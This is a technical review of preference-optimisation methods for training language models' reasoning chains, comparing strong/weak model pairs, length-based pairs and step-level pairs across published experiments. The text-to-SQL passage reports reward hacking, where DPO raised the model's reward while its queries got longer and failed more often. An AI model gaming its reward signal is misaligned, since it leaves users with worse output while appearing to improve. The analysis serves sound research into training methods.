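A developer who has neither an answer key nor good chains can take one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and mark the stronger model's response as chosen. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can work even if both responses are worse than what the model in training already writes. In this account, the method depends on the quality gap between the two responses, which the paper calls the delta.

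The clearest demonstration used the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that ranked three headings above two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at about 6. Fine-tuning moved the model towards the example, whereas DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two examples, far beyond either one. This is how weak data can improve a strong model, but any other consistent difference between the two responses can grow in the same way.

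Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier, where each model and the correct rule are directions in a high-dimensional space. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between a model and the correct rule, the model's accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. Training a student to prefer teacher $c$'s labels to teacher $r$'s moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions. The component of this difference along the correct rule is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever teacher $c$ is more accurate than teacher $r$, even if both are poor. Teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 have accuracies of about 67% and 60%, and their difference can still improve a student with a cosine of 0.8 and an accuracy of about 80%.

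Whether the student does improve depends on its own mistakes. The condition is

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle > 0$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine, $e_0$ is the part of the student's direction at right angles to the correct rule, and $e_\Delta$ is the same for the difference between the teachers. The product $\langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle$ measures how far that difference pushes the student deeper into its own errors. In a space with enough dimensions, two unrelated errors hardly overlap, so the first term wins for most pairs of teachers.

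That assumption is a concern in a specialist field because language models learn from much the same text and tend to share misconceptions. If both generators wrongly count the limitation period from signature equally often, the error is as common in the preferred chains as in the dispreferred ones, and training does nothing to correct it. If the stronger generator makes the mistake more consistently, perhaps because the weaker one doesn't reliably apply any rule, training on the pairs teaches the model to make it.

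Geng and colleagues tested the method on general benchmarks. They trained the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, to prefer responses from the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 over those from the 1.5-billion version. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's original preference data, in which GPT-4o had graded responses from much larger models, gave 63.0. Generating the chosen responses took about 6% of the original computation, and the method didn't need the GPT-4o grading, which had cost about $10,000. When GPT-4o relabelled the small models' pairs, its labels matched the size-based ones 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave 62.9.

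Widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses helped until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then the benefit levelled off. Two datasets made the model worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion version. The probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than anything the model can write, lowering the rejected one's probability suppresses good behaviour.

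### Olmo 3: a strong and a weak reasoner

The models in those experiments wrote ordinary responses, but in December 2025 the developers of Olmo 3 applied the method to long reasoning chains. Their earlier recipe needed responses from a varied pool of models and a judge to rank them, but few open models exposed their reasoning. So for each of 200,000 prompts, they had Qwen3 32B write the chosen chain and Qwen3 0.6B write the rejected one. They filtered the chosen responses by topic and for mentions of the generator's identity, but didn't filter the rejected ones because errors there might sharpen the contrast.

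*Olmo 3* also tested whether the rejected chains were needed. A development version of the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further fine-tuning on the chosen chains alone lowered that average to 64.5, with a lower score on every benchmark. DPO on the same chains, paired with the weak model's, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. *Olmo 3* conjectures that the model had already imitated better chains than these, so copying them could only make it worse.

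The released models gained more on LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 than on the other maths, reasoning and coding tests. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, the smaller model gained 6.7 points and the larger gained 9.5. The table gives other scores before and after DPO.

| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
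| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |

The smaller model's loss on MATH is well outside the usual variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. The larger model shows no such loss. Both models became worse at following exact instructions. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that includes law and medicine, barely changed at either size. Both models improved on the logic puzzles, which are the closest thing in the table to a test of inference alone. However, the puzzles state all their premises, while the limitation question requires the model to supply one.

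The seven-billion-parameter model also served for a comparison of starting points for reinforcement learning. These are averages over the same ten benchmarks.

| Training after pretraining | Average |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO therefore added 2.2 points even when reinforcement learning followed. These are single runs, and about a third of the gain comes from GPQA, the noisiest benchmark in the set. The model that skipped DPO scored slightly higher on ZebraLogic (63.1 against 62.9) and IFEval (82.8 against 82.3). The DPO model was more likely than the fine-tuned one to solve an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. This suggests that DPO helped the model solve new problems, as well as making it more reliable on those it could already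 solve sometimes.

For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a reasoning chain, the developers compared labels based on model size with labels from a judge. Pairs labelled by size raised the average benchmark score from 51.9 to 57.6, judged pairs raised it to 57.4, and both together raised it to 60.4. Most of the extra gain from combining them came from one benchmark, BigBench Hard. At first, the judged pairs did not improve on older data because nearly all the candidate responses were good. They began to help when the developers added weak models to the pool and always used the worst response as the rejected one.

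When pairs are labelled by model size, nobody has checked the chains in any particular pair. The stronger model may have written the worse chain, and the two models differ in much more than their reasoning. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) links much of the benefit to how coherently the steps follow from one another. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) find that style alone can predict which response is chosen.

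### Pairing long chains with short ones

Strong and weak generators differ in the length of their responses, among other things. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built their pairs around this difference in *Thinking Preference Optimization*. They first fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 17,000 long chains from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger reasoning model, and found that accuracy levelled off as training continued. They then used some of the same long chains as chosen responses. For the rejected responses, they used short solutions to the same questions from a small maths model.

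The long chains took many resources to produce but were used twice, and the short ones took very few. In most of the pairs (8,080), both chains reached the same answer, so the label did not depend on which answer was right. Yang and colleagues added 2,000 pairs with different answers for variety.

DPO on these pairs raised accuracy by a reported 8.6%, which is the average of the relative changes on five benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 55.3% to 57.4%. Nearly two-thirds of that rise came from AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, where the model got eight right instead of six. Its responses became 25.9% longer on average, and on one maths benchmark it used words such as "wait" and "hmm" more often. Training DeepSeek's own seven-billion-parameter model on the pairs raised its accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems from 87.4% to 91.2%, but the model solved four fewer AIME questions.

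Yang and colleagues compared three sets of 1,000 pairs, with average length differences of 621, 1,525 and 4,758 tokens. The set with the smallest difference gave the best overall results, but its lead over the set with the largest difference was mostly three AIME questions, so this is weak evidence for small differences. There is no sign that large differences are better, as they should be if length were what made the chosen chains better.

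Some developers now prefer shorter chains, which is another reason to doubt length as a label. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) uses a detector to find the point where a model's reasoning becomes redundant. The model writes several new continuations from that point. The shortest one that passes a correctness check becomes the chosen response, and the original continuation becomes the rejected one. In one example, the model had already worked out what day of the week 14 July 2030 falls on and confirmed it twice when the detector triggered. Longer chains may help a model that has only just learned to reason at length, while shorter ones suit a model that keeps rechecking its work. In either case, length is a sign of a particular model's bad habits but weak evidence of whether the reasoning is valid.

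In the limitation example, the grace-year chain has four steps and the sound chain has three, and both conclude that the claim is in time. A developer who kept only pairs in which both chains reached the correct answer, and then preferred the longer chain, would choose the grace-year chain, which relies on an invented rule.

### When there is no answer key

In much of law, medicine and ethics, no program can check the final answer, so answer-sorting does not work as described. Pang and colleagues say their recipe requires correct answers and a clear way to compare responses with them. The usual substitute is a judge model. *FinTrace* (2026) describes pairs for financial tasks in which a model calls a series of software tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each of the model's attempts with a reference solution, with the two shown in random order so that position would not affect the judgment.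 The developers kept a pair only if the judge preferred the reference.

This removes pairs with doubtful labels, but it also prevents the model's own attempt from ever being the chosen response. If the reference takes a poor approach and the model finds a better one, the pair is discarded. A judge that makes the same mistake as the reference will keep the pair with the wrong label.

Developers can create a rejected chain without an answer key by damaging a good one, provided that an expert vouches for the original and the damage certainly makes it worse. Law offers many clear cases. For example, if a time limit runs from the breach under a statute, a developer can alter a chain so that it wrongly counts from the signing of the contract. Clear cases are less common in ethics. If the original argument gives most weight to a promise and the altered version gives more weight to the harm of keeping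 it, many philosophers might defend the altered version, and marking it as rejected records the developer's own view.

Pairing a strong generator with a weak one produces a preference label for any question, even one that nobody can answer. But the evidence that one generator is stronger usually comes from tests with answer keys. In the Olmo 3 comparison, Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 and Qwen3 0.6B averaged 35.1 on benchmarks covering maths, code, general knowledge and instruction following. With a gap that wide, the larger model very likely reasons better about law too. However, the pairs mostly contrast competent chains with muddled ones, and a fluent, well-organised chain that contains an invented one-year grace period looks more like the larger model's work than the smaller one's.

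Length is just as easy to measure in any field, but Yang and colleagues also had an outside check on their chosen chains, because an earlier step had used a model to filter out incorrect maths solutions. Without such a check, a long, confident chain that goes wrong at its first step would rank above a short, correct one.

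## Pairs that isolate where two chains differ

A developer can take a chain up to the point where it goes wrong, find a better way to continue, and train the model only on the difference between the two continuations. In the longer version of the limitation example below, the rejected chain goes wrong at the fourth of six steps.

| Step | Chosen chain | Rejected chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The companies signed on 1 February 2018. | The companies signed on 1 February 2018. |
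| 2 | One breached the contract on 1 March 2019. | One breached the contract on 1 March 2019. |
| 3 | The other has six years to sue. | The other has six years to sue. |
| 4 | The period runs from the breach. | The period runs from signature. |
| 5 | It ends on 1 March 2025. | It ends on 1 February 2024. |
| 6 | The claim of 1 June 2024 is in time. | The claim of 1 June 2024 is out of time. |

Call the first three steps $p$ and the two continuations $w$ and $l$. Each chain's log-ratio is the log-ratio of $p$ plus that of its continuation, so the chosen chain's lead is

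$$[\,d(p) + d(w \mid p)\,] - [\,d(p) + d(l \mid p)\,] = d(w \mid p) - d(l \mid p)$$

Suppose training has added 0.6 to the log-probability of the shared steps, added 1.5 to that of the chosen continuation, and subtracted 2.0 from that of the rejected one. The log-ratio is then +2.1 for the chosen chain and −1.4 for the rejected chain, so the chosen chain leads by 3.5. The lead would be the same if the shared steps had contributed 0 or −5, so the DPO loss does not depend on their log-probability.

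This works only if the steps match word for word. Suppose the rejected chain opens with "Signature took place on 1 February 2018" and also rewords steps 2 and 3. DPO then raises the probability of one wording of three true statements and lowers the probability of another wording of the same statements. If every step has 20 tokens, half of the 120 tokens that DPO penalises belong to sound steps. Even if only the first step is reworded, steps 2 and 3 no longer cancel exactly, because the model predicts each token from all the text before it.

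Even with a shared opening, a pair that runs to the end also penalises steps 5 and 6 of the rejected chain, which follow correctly from the error in step 4. Ending the pair after step 4 avoids this.

### Finding the step to train on

The first methods of this kind were published in 2024 and tested on models much weaker than today's. The seven-billion-parameter models in these experiments scored at most about 56% on MATH, whereas the Olmo 3 model of that size scored 94.4% before any preference training. The results are useful for comparing types of pair, but they are little evidence of how much a current model would gain.

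*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) took its preference labels from the model's own search for an answer and needed no answer key. At each point, the model wrote ten possible next steps, rated each as "likely" or "impossible" to help, and continued from the best five. The steps on the path the search finally settled on became the chosen steps, and the alternatives written at the same points became the rejected ones. Each pair therefore compared two steps that followed the same opening.

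This training raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points across three models and seven datasets of questions, fact-checks and arithmetic. Llama 2 7B averaged 40.9% after this training, 38.3% after fine-tuning on the selected paths alone, and 39.1% when it ran the full search for every question. The search took 57 times as long as the trained model did, on average across the three models.

Zhang and colleagues also derived the cancellation, but they considered it a defect. When they paired complete paths from the search, the model learned nothing from the shared openings, which made up 28% of the length. Accuracy was 4.6% lower in relative terms than with single-step pairs, and also lower than with fine-tuning. Pairing at every step avoids the problem because each step in a shared opening also appears in a pair of its own. Cancellation does no harm if the model already writes sound openings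 reliably, but when the grace-year chain is preferred to the signature chain, the opening contains the mistake that most needs correcting.

Labelling is the weak point in specialist work. A model that treats limitation periods as running from signature will probably label the correct step "impossible" and then learn to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues also rejected every alternative to a chosen step, even any that the model had scored higher, although stricter selection made little difference to accuracy.

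Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, collected a model's wrong solutions to maths problems and had GPT-4 or a person check each one step by step until the first error. The model then wrote several new continuations from the last correct step. The chosen step was the first step of a continuation that reached the right answer. Lai and colleagues note that this step can still be wrong, so a person or GPT-4 may need to check it too. The loss covered only the chosen step and the erroneous one.

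Training on about 10,000 of these pairs raised MATH accuracy from 61.7% to 64.7% for a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, and from 54.8% to 55.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In a smaller comparison with 5,000 pairs, the larger model reached 64.1% with Step-DPO and 62.5% with plain DPO.

The smaller model reached 55.8% with its own corrections and 55.1% with GPT-4's, a difference of about 35 questions in 5,000. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the very low probability the model initially gives GPT-4's wording, which makes that wording hard to learn. If the same holds in law, a lawyer who spots an error might do better to have the model rewrite the step and then check the result than to write the correction.

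*CPL* (2024) argued that methods built around the first error explore too few possible lines of reasoning, and proposed weighting pairs by how much their steps differ in value.

*Reasoning Paths Optimization* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) labelled branches by their final answers. The model wrote a reference chain that reached the right answer. From each point along that chain, it wrote new endings until it had one that reached the right answer and one that didn't. The loss compared the two endings and left out the steps before them. A separate term raised the probability of the reference chain.

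Llama 3 8B reached 64.2% on GSM8K with this method. Pairs of whole chains gave 61.7% with the same type of preference loss and 58.5% with DPO. When Chia and colleagues used the DPO loss in their method, the score was 60.7%, so both the branching and the choice of loss seem to have mattered. The method's advantage was larger on problems that took more steps. But because the endings run to the answer, training on the pairs still penalises valid deductions from a wrong step, and an ending that is right by luck can still be the preferred one.

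### Estimating a step's value by completing the chain

Another way to grade a step is to stop the chain there, have the model finish it $N$ times, and count how often it succeeds:

$$V(s_i) = \frac{\text{completions from } s_i \text{ that reach the right answer}}{N}$$

Suppose that in the six-step example, 6 of 10 completions succeed from the end of step 3. If step 4 is "the period runs from the breach", 9 of 10 succeed, but if it is "the period runs from signature", only 2 do. The drop from 0.6 to 0.2 places the error at step 4 without anyone having to read the step.

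Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, trained a reward model to predict these counts so they didn't have to run completions for every new chain. They scored each chain by multiplying the predictions for its steps, which let them rank two chains that both reached the right answer. Their pairs still consisted of whole chains, with no shared opening.

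On LogiQA-v2, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, adding these pairs to ordinary answer-sorted ones raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 53.1% to 55.5%. The method didn't help Gemma 2B on MATH, where accuracy fell from 16.0% to 15.7%. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the model was too weak at these problems for its completions to give reliable estimates.

They also had GPT-4 compare the reasoning on 261 logic questions that both versions of the Llama model had answered correctly. It judged the version trained with step values better overall on 67.8% of them and more reasonable on 52.5%. This is better evidence about reasoning than an accuracy score, since both versions had the right answers. But GPT-4 also found nearly 60% of that model's responses more concise, possibly because multiplying predictions below one favours short chains. Its overall preference may therefore be partly for brevity.

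Completion counts measure what the model tends to do after a step, not whether the step is correct. If the model often follows the mistaken step "the period runs from signature" with an invented grace year, many completions will reach the right answer despite both errors, and the mistaken step will get a high value.

The counts also take a lot of compute. With 32 chains per question, six steps per chain and eight completions per step, one question takes 1,536 completions. *Full-Step-DPO* avoids the extra completions by labelling every step 1 if its chain reached the right answer and 0 if it didn't. A reward model trained on many such chains should learn to give low scores to steps that mostly appear in failures. When the developers used this reward model to select among sampled solutions, running more completions changed accuracy by only about a point. But because the labels depend only on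 the chain's final answer, a step that invents a rule still gets a 1 if the answer is right.

The method then trains on whole chains but gives each step its own weight in the update, with the weights in each chain summing to one. A step's weight is proportional to $e^{\gamma r_i}$ in the chosen chain and to $e^{-\gamma r_i}$ in the rejected one, where $r_i$ is the step's score between 0 and 1. At the developers' setting of $\gamma = 0.5$, the largest weight in a chain is at most 1.65 times the smallest, so the adjustment is mild.

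Shared steps no longer cancel exactly under this rule. Suppose every sound step in the six-step example scores 0.9 and steps 4 to 6 of the rejected chain score 0.1. Each shared step then has a weight of 0.167 in the chosen chain and 0.134 in the rejected one, so training makes that step slightly more likely.

The table shows accuracy on MATH for four fine-tuned models.

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
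|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

DPO is a poor baseline here because it collapsed on Qwen2, although Lai and colleagues had reached 55.0% with DPO on the same fine-tuned model. Step-DPO is a more informative baseline. Full-Step-DPO beats it by 1.6 and 3.2 points on the two weaker models, but by only 0.3 and 0.5 on the stronger ones.

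### Step pairs as reinforcement learning

There is also a theoretical argument for comparing steps. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, define a step's advantage as the value after the step minus the value before it, $A_i = V(s_i) - V(s_{i-1})$. In the example, the correct fourth step has an advantage of +0.3 and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.4.

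Now suppose that the model writes an opening and two possible next steps, and that a step is more likely to be the chosen one the larger its advantage over the other. Setlur and colleagues proved that DPO on such pairs has the same optimal model as this reinforcement learning objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})\, \exp(A_i/\beta)\Big]$$

The average is over chains that the starting model writes, so the objective has the model imitate its own steps, with more weight on those that improve its chances. At $\beta = 0.5$, the correct fourth step has a weight of 1.82, the wrong one has a weight of 0.45, and a step that leaves the chances unchanged has a weight of 1. The developer never computes these weights, because the way the pairs are drawn implies them.

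If this argument is right, training will have the most effect at the steps where a choice decides the outcome. It should also make the model less likely to take bad steps that happen to appear in correct solutions, whereas fine-tuning would reinforce those steps. Pairing right and wrong solutions arbitrarily should work badly, because it implies the wrong value for many steps.

Experiments mostly support training on pairs that isolate where two chains differ. When Setlur and colleagues inserted misleading steps into correct solutions, a model fine-tuned on the altered solutions did worse than the model that had written the originals. Training on step-based pairs matched fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic problems. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions matched only twice as many, and arbitrary pairs didn't improve on the fine-tuned model. *GPO* (2025) proves a similar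 equivalence, and its method, which trains from critical steps, beat plain DPO by 1.1 to 6.7 points on all seven benchmark scores it reports.

However, most of Setlur and colleagues' experiments did not use the pairs described in their theorem. They paired a complete correct solution with a wrong solution cut off at its lowest-value step, and the two did not share opening steps. Training therefore still penalized the sound steps before the error, though not those after it. The eightfold gain is good evidence for cutting a rejected chain at its critical step, but weaker evidence for the exact cancellation.

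### Choosing a method and carrying it out

A chain can also fail because its method is unsuitable, in which case it may contain no wrong step. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) trains the choice of method and its execution separately. For each of 450 maths problems, a model wrote one chain with each of eight strategies, such as working backwards from the goal. A judge model scored the chains from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence.

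The first stage pairs the best-scoring chain for each problem with each of the other seven, which gives 3,150 pairs. For the second stage, the model repairs its low-scoring chains without changing strategy. Most of the 2,680 second-stage pairs match a repaired chain with its original.

Mixing the two kinds of pair can train a model towards poor strategies, because a careful chain with a poor strategy may be preferred to a careless chain with a good one.

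The table shows accuracy for an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on three sets of advanced maths problems.

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| Continuous-Utility DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Both | 71.9 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

Mohsin and colleagues conclude that choosing a strategy is the main bottleneck. Their DeepMath results suggest otherwise, since the first stage raised accuracy by 1.9 points and the second by 3.7. The test sets are also small, with 150 problems each. Outside maths, the method scored 83.3% on a test of finding the most likely explanation for two observations, compared with 80.1% for ordinary DPO.

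The first-stage labels don't fully separate strategy from execution either, because with only one chain per strategy, the strategy labeled best may be the one the model happened to carry out well. Averaging results over several chains per strategy would make the labels more reliable.

Isolating the difference between two chains matters more in fields with several legitimate methods. A lawyer can interpret a statute by its wording or by its purpose, and a moral argument can start from duties or from consequences. If the duty-based arguments in a mixed dataset are better written, the model may learn to argue from duties. Pairs that stay within one method can teach the model to apply it better without ranking it against the others. The developer can then decide separately whether to train the model to prefer one method, which may make sense in law if a court has settled which reading applies.

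### Where step labels break down

All these methods require dividing a chain into steps. Lai and colleagues prompted the model to number its steps, and Chia and colleagues split the text into sentences. Both work for short maths solutions. But a single sentence in a legal opinion may state a rule, note an exception and apply both to the facts, so one label must cover all three. Long chains from current reasoning models are also hard to divide, because the model may drop an idea and return to it pages later.

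Step boundaries are clearer for agents, since each action can count as a step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, a method that intervenes on individual steps to find the one that caused a failure, then pairs that step with a validated correction.

Omissions are harder to label because there is no wrong text to reject. Suppose the two companies had agreed in writing to suspend the limitation period for a year. A chain that never mentions the agreement can be accurate in every sentence until it gives the wrong deadline. A judge looking for the first error would probably mark that deadline, even though it follows from the earlier steps. A better pair would branch earlier, with a chosen step for checking whether anything suspended the period and a rejected step that begins the calculation without that check. But the rejected step would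 then be a true statement, and someone would have to know the field well enough to notice the omission.

Some steps are wrong only in some contexts. "The period runs from signature" is correct if the contract contained a promise that was already broken when the companies signed, because the breach then falls on the day of signature. The sentence is also harmless in a chain that considers the idea and later rejects it. A judge who stops at the first false statement would penalise that chain, but scoring by completion counts might not, because the model usually recovers.

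A step pair includes the question and the earlier steps, so its label can be right for that case, but the model may generalise wrongly from it. If the step with "breach" is preferred in every training pair, the model can reduce the loss by learning to prefer the word, without learning why the date of breach matters. Adding pairs whose facts make the date of signature the right starting point would make that shortcut fail.

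## Which part of a pair the model learns from

The shortcut with the word "breach" is an example of a general problem. Two chains about the same question usually differ in several ways at once. One may reach the right answer, reason more soundly, use more headings and run longer. The DPO loss falls whichever of these differences the model learns. Several studies have tried to find out which differences matter.

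### Whether there is any reasoning

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query in SQL. Its training sets usually contain the question, a description of the database and the correct query, but no reasoning. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this task to compare DPO with and without reasoning in the pairs. Their main benchmark was Bird, which has 9,428 training questions and 1,534 test questions about databases from 37 professional fields.

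Liu and colleagues trained ten models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters in two stages. Each model first learned to imitate the correct queries. It then wrote 16 queries for every training question, and a program ran them against the database. A query that returned the right records was paired with one that didn't to form a preference pair for DPO. DPO lowered accuracy in six of the ten models, and the average change was −0.2 points. On one of the models, they also tried other values of $\beta$, an added likelihood term and a different preference loss, but none of these raised accuracy by as much as 1.5 points.

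They then repeated both stages with reasoning. GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 step-by-step derivations for each question, given the correct query, and the models learned to imitate them. The preference labels still depended only on whether the query returned the right records, but each response now included the model's reasoning. DPO raised the accuracy of all ten models by 0.8 to 4.5 points, with an average of 2.6.

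Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving performance on the task. In DPO, a response's reward is its log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$. With bare queries, the reward for the model's own output kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. After DPO, its queries were 27% longer, and the share that failed to run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. With reasoning, query length barely changed, and the share of queries that failed to run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%. Likelihood displacement may also have contributed, since a correct and an incorrect query for the same question can be nearly identical. The correct queries average 44 tokens and the derivations 404, so including reasoning gives the two responses many more tokens in which to differ.

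DPO with reasoning helped most with errors that take several steps to avoid. It corrected 32% of the queries that linked tables wrongly, compared with 16% for DPO on bare queries. For invented table and column names, which a model can avoid by checking the database description, the figures were 27% and 24%. Each percentage is based on a few dozen errors, and the two versions of the model made different errors before DPO.

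Liu and colleagues tested whether the quality of the derivations mattered by having models of different sizes write them and training the same seven-billion-parameter model on each set.

| Who wrote the derivations | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (bare queries) | 58.8 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 54.3 | 60.6 |
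| GPT-4o-mini | 57.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 59.3 | 62.5 |

They conclude that the step-by-step form is what helps DPO, because even derivations written by the smallest model led to a gain of 18 points. But most of that gain repaired the harm done by imitating poor derivations, and the model ended up no better than the one that had never seen any. Including reasoning in the pair seems to make DPO effective, but the quality of the reasoning still affects how good the model becomes. The comparison with bare queries is also imperfect, because the reasoning version had 16 fine-tuning examples per question instead of one.

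Preference pairs can also teach a model to write out reasoning without making that reasoning any better. Pairs ranked as in *CantoneseLLM v2* can have this effect, because a judge model scored reasoning on two scales from 1 to 5 and gave responses with no reasoning a 1 on both.

*Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) reports the opposite problem. The developers wanted DPO to improve how a fictional character speaks, but the model learned to distinguish chosen from rejected responses by their reasoning instead of their dialogue. They fixed this by putting the chosen response's reasoning chain in both responses of every pair, so that the chain cancelled out of the loss. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to change the reasoning, because the model learned readily from the chain.

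### Right and wrong answers

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues at Capital One asked how much of what a model learns from a pair depends on whether the answer is right. They sampled chains from a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 3,500 maths problems and built four sets of pairs, listed here with the preferred chain's answer first: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Nemotron model on each set with DPO.

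Before training, the larger model averaged about 71.1% on seven maths benchmarks. Of the four trained versions, the one trained to prefer right answers over wrong ones did best, at 73.0%, and the one trained on pairs of wrong answers did worst, at 71.9%. Even the reversed pairs, which marked wrong answers as better than right ones, left the model slightly above its starting point. Lee and colleagues conclude that correct answers contribute to the training signal but don't dominate it.

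A spread of 1.1 points is too small to rank the four sets. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on small maths benchmarks, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 points, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. Lee and colleagues averaged 16 solutions per problem on their three smallest benchmarks, which reduces this noise but does not remove it. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), scores on 30-problem AIME sets still had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points with 32 solutions per problem.

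On the other four benchmarks, Lee and colleagues took one solution per problem. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes single runs on three of these benchmarks as much more robust because they have 272 to 675 problems. But when a model solves about half of 272 problems, chance can still produce a standard error of up to three points. Across all seven benchmarks, the standard error of the overall average is very roughly half to three-quarters of a point. The best and worst of four equally good models would then typically differ by 1.0 to 1.5 points, about the spread Lee and colleagues found.

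The gains over the untrained model are somewhat more convincing, because all four versions improved. But Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each training run, which favours the trained models over the untrained one. If the choice between two right or two wrong chains was arbitrary, those pairs contained no consistent difference, and any gain from them would have to come from chance, checkpoint selection or some general effect of further training.

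The experiment is better evidence against a large effect. If the model learned mainly from whether answers were right, reversing the labels should have done visible harm, and it didn't. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a twentieth of the one Liu and colleagues used for models of this size. At such a low rate, even a strongly informative label might have changed the scores very little.

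### The quality of the steps

If correctness isn't the main signal, the most likely alternative is the reasoning itself. Lee and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-OSS-120b, grade each chain five times on five dimensions, from 1 to 5, and averaged the five gradings. The chains came from s1, a family of reasoning models. The last two columns show how much higher the chosen chain scored, on average, when the rejected one came from the three-billion-parameter s1 model.

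| Dimension | What earns a high grade | Lead with a 7B chosen model | Lead with a 32B chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Uses the values and constraints in the problem and invents none | 1.06 | 1.71 |
| Strategy coherence | The overall plan suits the problem | 0.92 | 1.76 |
| Step coherence | Each step follows from the one before | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| Computational precision | No slips in arithmetic or signs | 0.85 | 1.67 |
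| Signal-to-noise | Little repetition, digression or commentary | 0.53 | 1.21 |

As the chosen model became more capable, all five leads widened. The trained model's maths scores hardly changed, but its science and programming scores improved steadily. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to the wider quality gaps, but they could equally come from anything else that changes as the chosen model grows, including its style.

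For a more direct test, they took 16,500 pairs that ranked s1-32B above s1-3B and selected those with the largest lead on each dimension in turn. Training on the top 1,000 pairs raised accuracy on hard maths problems by up to 2.3 points. Training on the top 5,000 brought it to within 0.65 points of the 60% that the full set produced. Step coherence was the most consistent criterion, giving the best or nearly the best results across subset sizes and subjects.

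It is hard to credit step coherence, however, because the dimensions overlap so much. Of the 1,000 pairs with the largest lead in step coherence, 871 were also among the top 1,000 for strategy coherence, so any difference between the two criteria at that size comes from the other 129 pairs in each set. The comparison also has no random set of 5,000 pairs, so it may show only that 5,000 pairs are enough, regardless of how they are chosen.

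Coherence is also an incomplete guide in a specialist field. The grace-year chain from the limitation example would probably score well on coherence, because its steps follow logically even though it gets the law wrong. The factuality grade might also miss the error, because it covers facts given in the problem, and the invented rule is a claim about the law. A legal version of this scheme would also need a grade for whether each rule has a source.

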